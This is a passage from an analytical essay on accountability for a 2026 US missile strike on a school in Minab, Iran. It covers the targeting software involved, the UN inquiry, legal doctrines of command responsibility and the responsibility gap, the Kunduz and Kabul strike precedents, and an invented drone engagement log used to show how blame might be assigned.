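No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack, although such reviews had become routine, if optional. Officials in the inquiry blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. The cuts alone would have slowed reviews considerably. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take ten people 50 hours, but one person more than 12 working weeks.

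This failure was organisational, and Hegseth and the commanders who planned the operation were the ones who could have prevented it. The review might not have saved the school, as Bloomberg acknowledges. A specialist who relied on the main database would have seen the site listed as a Guard facility. But a specialist looking for civilians would have had a reason to check a map or a recent image, and the school operated openly.

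After these steps, the launch crews were the least able to notice anything wrong, because they had a set of coordinates but could not see the playground.

### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council created the fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022. On 17 September 2026 the mission announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires, and the report is not legally binding.

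Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. That conclusion rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* explains that the mission relied partly on evidence that more than one missile hit the school. The mission also found no sign that anyone used the school for military purposes, and concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

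Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for Antiwar.com, summarises this as a finding that the United States "intentionally targeted" a school building. The mission found that American forces aimed at the building, but did not find that they knew it was full of children. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it found that they were reckless, meaning that they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead.

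The evidence for that awareness is contested. The mission cited statements by President Donald Trump and Hegseth that dismissed safeguards for civilians, but those are weak evidence of what the people who approved this target knew. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings on the Minab record, those would be much stronger evidence. Gabor Rona, writing for the legal publication Lawfare, also thought the mission could have made a more convincing case (Rona, 2026, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*).

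The mission found that the United States had acted on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. That does not fit the account officials gave Bloomberg, in which the site was on the list because of its old classification. If there was a tip about a commander, someone had looked at Minab individually shortly before the attack, and the failure to notice a school would be harder to excuse.

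### The government's position and the unpublished report

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American, according to Bloomberg's sources, but Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, came closest to an admission on 19 May, when he told the House of Representatives that the inquiry had "correlated" the impact with an American strike. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN report, and officials repeat that the United States does not target civilians.

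The Pentagon has not published its own report, and ABC Color confirmed on 27 November, nine months after the strike, that the findings were still secret. The full inquiry began in March under a general from outside Centcom, who submitted findings in April, according to CNN's account in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to trace mistakes going back years. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth were telling staff that it would stay unpublished until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

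The secrecy also applied inside the armed forces. CNN's sources said Centcom let only a few officers see what the inquiry had learned from its interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Officers choosing new targets from the same databases therefore had little chance to learn from the error.

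Congress has tried to force publication. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate draft has similar language. Under the House wording, however, the 30 days would not start while officials maintain that the inquiry is ongoing.

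Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, went further and tried to impeach Hegseth. One of the eight articles blamed Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm staff for the deaths at the school, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*. The House blocked the resolution on 10 November. Hegseth called it sabotage and described the operations as lawful, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). Democrats backed the effort and could revive it once they control Congress in January. Relatives of the dead are suing the United States for compensation in a Tehran court, which held the first hearing on 24 November.

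### What nobody can yet show about the software

More than 120 Democratic members of the House asked Hegseth on 12 March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its inquiry continued. Officials have since confirmed that the site passed through Maven, but this does not establish that Maven caused the strike, and the facts needed to settle that question are not public.

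| Open question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maven show its users that the Minab record was out of date? | People saw a warning and went ahead | Any warning in the database never reached the people using Maven |
| Could Maven read the system that held the 2019 note? | The software had the evidence and did not bring it up | Even a perfect analysis of Maven's data would have missed the note |
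| Did Maven's own ranking put the site on the first-day list? | The software helped pick the school out of many candidates | Staff had already chosen it, and Maven only processed the choice |
| Did anyone open a recent image of the site? | A person failed to recognise the school or to act on it | The decision rested on the old record, whatever the software did |

One argument that the software played only a small part is that the wrong classification came first. The error had survived for years when staff were under no pressure to prepare 1,000 targets, so more time alone might not have corrected it. But Maven helped make it possible to strike so many targets on the first day. With slower tools, Centcom might have had to choose a shorter list, which might not have included the school. Staff might also have looked for stale data themselves if they had not expected the software to find it.

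Outsiders cannot easily test Palantir's statement that there is no evidence against its software, and the company has an obvious interest in the software being cleared. The investigators were better placed to judge because, according to The Free Press Journal, they examined the intelligence databases, satellite images, targeting records, communications and computer logs.

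## Keeping people accountable for what a mixed force does

Investigators can explain how a strike such as the one at Minab went wrong without settling who is responsible for it. "Responsible" can mean at least five things, and each requires different evidence.

| Kind of responsibility | What investigators must show | Who answers | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | The person could have known better and acted differently | A person | Blame, apology |
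| Criminal guilt | The person committed a crime, with the intent or knowledge the law requires | A person, and in some countries a company | Prison or a fine |
| Military discipline | The person broke an order or neglected a duty | A member of the armed forces | Reprimand, retraining, loss of command |
| State responsibility | People acting for the state broke international law | The state | Compensation, apology |
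| Company liability | The product was defective, or the supplier broke its contract or hid a danger | The supplier | Damages, lost contracts |

One form of legal responsibility often exists without another. A US court-martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty for neglect alone, but most war crimes require more than neglect. A state can break the law of war even if none of its soldiers is guilty of a crime, which is why SIPRI (2022), a study by a Stockholm peace research institute, analyses state responsibility and individual guilt separately.

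Companies are the hardest to hold accountable. The International Criminal Court tries only people. American prosecutors can charge a company for what its agents do on its behalf, but German criminal law does not allow this. Civil claims can also fail, because the US Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects suppliers of military equipment from claims over its design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not. A company that sells the same software to many customers may find it harder to use this defence, because the government did not specify the design.

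### Where command responsibility strains

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It is separate from the guilt of a commander who orders an unlawful attack. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the doctrine from a tribunal's ruling that commanders could be held responsible for what they failed to prevent, through to Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute. A prosecutor has to prove that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures.

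Effective control means the "material ability" to prevent or repress crimes. The judges who convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, in a ruling later overturned on appeal, listed ten signs of it, including the power to give orders, discipline troops and withdraw them. The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias think these signs can apply to a machine, since a commander can replace it, recall it or limit it to one area. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that a commander can do the same with any weapon, such as a howitzer, and that this doesn't make the weapon a subordinate.

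To be held responsible, a commander must have known that subordinates had committed crimes or were about to. Under the court's statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known". Earlier reports of abuse by a platoon could give a commander that knowledge. But a commander who knows that a munition misidentifies its target in 2% of attacks knows only that mistakes will happen, and an honest mistake is usually not a war crime.

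The third element covers the duties to prevent crimes, repress them and refer them to the authorities. A commander can ground a drone but cannot punish it or send it for trial. Buchan and Tsagourias would count reprogramming or deactivation as punishment. Spadaro rejects this and argues that a commander who can never perform two of the three duties lacks effective control in the first place.

The most serious obstacle is that somebody must have committed a crime, and a machine cannot have criminal intent. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the unlawful act is enough. They draw an analogy with a soldier who kills civilians but has an excuse such as mental incapacity, where the soldier's superior may still be liable. Spadaro points out that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has the required state of mind. Her reading fits the doctrine better, because theirs could make a commander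 a war criminal when nobody intended or foresaw any crime.

Command responsibility still applies when people use machines. If an operator deliberately sends a munition into a crowded market and the operator's superior knew of the plan and did nothing, both can be guilty. It is harder to hold someone responsible when the order was lawful and the operator acted honestly, but the munition hit a bus.

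### The responsibility gap and the replies to it

Andreas Matthias described this difficulty more generally in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. But if a machine keeps learning, neither can predict its behaviour, so it seems unfair to blame them. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

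Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this into a case against autonomous weapons. He holds that a war is fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He then imagines an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it has learned from experience, they also could not have predicted what it would do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
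- The commander accepted a risk, as with long-range artillery. But the more the aircraft truly chooses its own targets, the less the commander controls the result.
- The aircraft cannot suffer in any way that would make it possible to punish it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the victims, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to an officer who takes the blame without having had control.

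Sparrow's argument is about future weapons, and he accepts that existing ones are comparable to artillery. But he also asks whether a pilot is responsible for an attack based on a computer's false label, and that question already applies to an officer who uses targeting software.

One reply is that commanders answer for the decision to use the weapon. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility. A commander can't predict which attack will go wrong but can know from tests that 2% will, and can limit the munition's use accordingly. This approach works well for software that stays the same after testing, but less well for software that keeps learning or for a fault that no reasonable test would have found.

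Some philosophers would close the remaining gap in responsibility by having officers agree in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. Devitt's advance control directives also aim to establish responsibility before an attack. Such an agreement could oblige an officer to explain a mistake or resign over it, but it could not make an innocent officer guilty of a crime. The officer may also have had little freedom to refuse the agreement.

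Another reply is that a state can pay for the harm without anyone proving fault. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects already makes a state liable for damage its satellites cause on the ground, however careful it was. Under a similar rule for autonomous weapons, sometimes called a "war tort", a bereaved family would not have to find the fault in the code, and governments would have a financial reason to test weapons properly. But Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, which they would not learn from a payment.

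A third reply is that large human organisations have the same gap, so machines did not create it. Many people may each make a small error, none serious enough to punish. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes agency as distributed between people and machines, and traces machines' behaviour to choices by the people who designed them and labelled their data. On this view, many people may be responsible, and the task is to work out each one's share. That is harder with machines because investigators can interview an analyst but have to reconstruct what software did from records.

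### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can also fill the gap by blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident and protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened.

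One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation, and early accounts focused on their errors.

A reviewer who has 20 seconds to approve a target, and sees only a label and one picture, is in a similar position. The reviewer's name is on the approval, but the people who chose the display and the time limit are harder to identify, so an inquiry may wrongly focus on the reviewer alone. The British inquiry into the Tornado shot down in 2003 avoided this mistake by also examining the Patriot crew's training and the system's criteria.

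The last person in the chain can still be at fault, though, because some operators have the time and information to stop an attack but do not. People can also blame the machine to protect themselves. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. An officer who overrode a warning could exploit that tendency by claiming that the software chose the target.

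### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

An American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) shows that many people had a chance to prevent the attack. The report uses an earlier count of 30 dead.

The aircraft was supporting American and Afghan special forces, and its intended target was a compound about 400 metres from the hospital. The aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early, before the crew received the usual information, and one of its main communications systems failed on the way. The coordinates from the ground pointed to an empty field. The crew looked around, found the hospital about 300 metres away, and asked whether it was the target. The American ground commander, who could not see either compound, checked with the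 Afghans and said yes.

Nobody compared the building's position with the no-strike list, which had included the hospital since October 2014. MSF had also sent the hospital's location to several headquarters that week. When the crew entered the coordinates again from a better position, they saw a different compound and asked for a description. The reply mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, and the crew decided that the hospital matched. One of them voiced concern that the description was vague.

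The aircrew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds in half an hour. MSF staff and others began alerting military commands 11 minutes into the attack, but the commands took almost 20 minutes to realise what the aircraft was hitting.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reports that one officer was suspended from command and sent out of Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two had to retrain. Nobody faced criminal charges. CENTCOM (2016) acknowledged that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. The UN mission read the term more broadly for Minab, where it relied on recklessness.

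The military also made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. It began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off, so crews no longer depended on a radio link to receive it.

General John Campbell appointed three generals from outside Afghanistan to investigate the hospital strike, but he commanded the forces under investigation. His headquarters was among those that had known the hospital's location. The investigators blamed leadership failures at many levels. Campbell rejected some of their general findings as unrelated to the strike's immediate cause and replaced their recommendations. He may have had good reasons, but an officer in his position should not have made the final decision about which failures counted. *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* (Eckel, 2016)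 reports that the Pentagon rebuffed calls for an independent investigation.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a bomber killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport, a US strike team followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours. Intelligence had suggested that Islamic State would use such a car in its next attack. As many as six Reaper drones watched a compound linked to the group, and the team picked out the Corolla when it stopped there. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The team mistook water jugs in his car for containers of explosives, according to the Washington Examiner's *US gives no answer on relocations, compensation for drone strike victims’ family* (2024). One missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

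General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, told reporters on 17 September, "I am fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome," according to the transcript in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021).

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the case. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that his team interviewed 29 people, including 22 who took part in the operation. Said found confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new evidence to an existing belief, and poor communication between the strike team and the people supporting it. A careful look at the video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. But he found no violation of law or criminal negligence, and described the failure as "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved" (quoted in TAG24's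 *Pentagon finds itself not guilty in Kabul drone strike*). His full report is classified, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

Said left decisions about discipline to commanders. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked two of them, including McKenzie, for recommendations. The two made recommendations about procedures and did not propose punishing anyone. On 13 December the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said he did not expect anyone to be held personally accountable, because the cause was a breakdown in process and not negligence or poor leadership. Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the outcome as part of a repeated failure to respond to civilian harm. McKenzie's acceptance of "full" responsibility led to no discipline for him or anyone else.

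Compensation was slow too. Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) explains that US condolence payments are discretionary expressions of sympathy, so families have no right to them. The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023) reported that the promised money was still unpaid in May 2023, and one of Ahmadi's brothers told the Washington Examiner in February 2024 that the family still had not received it.

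The Kabul strike supports the argument that a human organisation can have a responsibility gap, and weakens the argument that payment by the state can easily make up for one. The two strikes had different outcomes partly because the Kunduz investigators could identify rules that particular people had broken, whereas the Kabul investigators found many errors but no duty that anyone had clearly neglected. A force that wants to hold people accountable therefore has to assign duties beforehand.

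### A name for each decision

For the strike drones over the invented town, the mission order could name six people:

- a technical officer, who accepts each software version and checks that testers tried it in similar conditions;
- an intelligence officer, who keeps the map and the no-strike list current;
- the brigade commander, who sets the drones' limits;
- a reviewer for each shift, who identifies targets and may refuse any of them;
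- a watch officer, who provides extra sensors and protects the reviewer's time;
- a records officer from outside the targeting staff, who preserves the logs.

Each person held accountable needs a deputy and a recorded handover, or nobody will answer for a mistake made at the change of shift. Each also needs the power to do the job. A reviewer who cannot refuse approval would only be a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for actions they had little control over.

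The chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons proposed in April 2026 that states operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. The proposal would also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters. A commander's signature on a mission's limits would mean little if the drones could change those limits.

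An article on The Cove suggests a spoken check before a strike. The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any doubts about the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorising the strike. The article also suggests that a lawyer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. People can come to perform spoken checks without thinking, but the checks leave a record that the commander heard the doubts.

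### An invented engagement log

In this example, one of the brigade's drones mistakes a parked drilling rig for a rocket launcher.

| Time | Log entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00:00 | Capt. Hale releases software version 4.2; the test report on file covers 4.1 | Whether anyone tested the version in use |
| 06:10:00 | Col. Lane signs the limits: launchers only, one attack per approval, reviewer may refuse | Whether the drone and staff kept to the order |
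| 10:12:05 | Drone 4 flags a lorry in infrared: "rocket launcher" 0.91, "drilling rig" 0.07 | Whether the same software gives the same result again |
| 10:12:09 | Sgt. Moss's screen shows the image and last year's map, without the label | What the reviewer could see |
| 10:12:40 | Moss records a first judgement: "Lorry, long frame, type uncertain" | What the reviewer thought before seeing the label |
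| 10:12:42 | The screen adds "rocket launcher" 0.91, but not the second label | Whether the display left out a reason for doubt |
| 10:13:05 | Moss asks for a daylight picture | Whether the reviewer looked for better evidence |
| 10:13:20 | Lt. Cole refuses: "No drone free, decide now" | Whether this was true |
| 10:14:05 | Moss confirms: "Frame matches label"; rejects waiting and refusing | The time spent, the reason and the alternatives |
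| 10:14:09 | Headquarters sends the attack order, which expires at 10:16:00 | Whether the approval was still current |
| 10:15:10 | Drone 4 has kept the lorry in view, detects nobody within 50 metres and attacks | What the drone's sensors missed |
| 10:31:00 | An analyst identifies the wreck as a drilling rig and reports two dead | When the force knew, and whether it then preserved the evidence |

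Moss had the case for 116 seconds, although the commander's plan allowed about half an hour. The software's label was the only new evidence that came in between "uncertain" and "confirm". Moss had the authority to refuse and might deserve a reprimand or retraining, but Cole had pressured Moss and the display had hidden the second label.

Suppose the fleet's log shows that a drone with a daylight camera was three minutes away and had no task. Then Cole's answer was false. If Cole knew that or failed to check, Cole should be disciplined more severely than Moss.

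Hale broke a duty by releasing a version without a test report. To find out whether this contributed to the deaths, investigators can run version 4.1 on the same image. If it also reports a launcher, the update did not cause that error. If it reports a drilling rig, they need to know whether the supplier warned Hale about the change. Lane's responsibility depends on other evidence, such as earlier logs showing that Cole hurried reviewers and Lane did nothing about it.

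Nothing here suggests that anyone knowingly attacked civilians, so there is probably no crime to which command responsibility could apply. But the force could have taken a daylight picture and did not, which is good evidence that the state failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The families would have a strong case for compensation even if no court convicted anyone.

This log, like the records that the Senate's draft defence bill would require, is useful only if the force also keeps the original images and the exact software, with its settings. Recording the version number isn't enough, because the supplier may delete that version. The clocks on the drone and at headquarters must agree, and the records officer needs a copy that the targeting staff cannot alter. Even a complete log shows only what was on Moss's screen, so investigators would still need to ask what Moss noticed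 and how free Moss felt to refuse.

### Independent inquiries and incident reports

When the command involved runs the inquiry, as at Kunduz, investigators can start quickly and read secret files, and their findings can lead directly to discipline. However, the commander who receives the findings may have reason to protect the headquarters. Using an inspector general from outside the chain of command, as at Kabul, removes part of that conflict of interest. This helps less if the report stays secret and the commanders involved again decide on discipline.

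After Kunduz, MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a body that Additional Protocol I created. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it. The UN mission on Minab went ahead without American help, which made it independent but left it without the targeting records.

A permanent national body, modelled on the boards that investigate civil air accidents, could combine access with independence. Its investigators would need security clearances, the power to seize logs immediately, and a deadline for publishing a summary. Governments would still decide what it could declassify. A smaller reform would keep the inspector general but take disciplinary decisions away from anyone whose conduct the inquiry had examined.

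Incident reporting, by contrast, is meant to find faults before they kill anyone. American civil aviation encourages it by having NASA, not the aviation regulator, collect confidential reports from pilots and others. The regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A reviewer who rejected a target because the software had mislabelled a drilling rig as a launcher could file the same kind of report.

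The reports need to reach a central office, such as the repository the Senate's draft proposes. If ten brigades each see this mistake twice, each may dismiss it as chance, but 20 reports together would point to a fault in the software. The Cove article proposes that units record the model, its confidence score and the checks made for each AI-derived strike, and that higher formations review the records together.

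Protection for people who report should not cover deliberate wrongdoing or the engagement log. Otherwise an officer could keep the main evidence of a wrong strike from a prosecutor by reporting the strike first.
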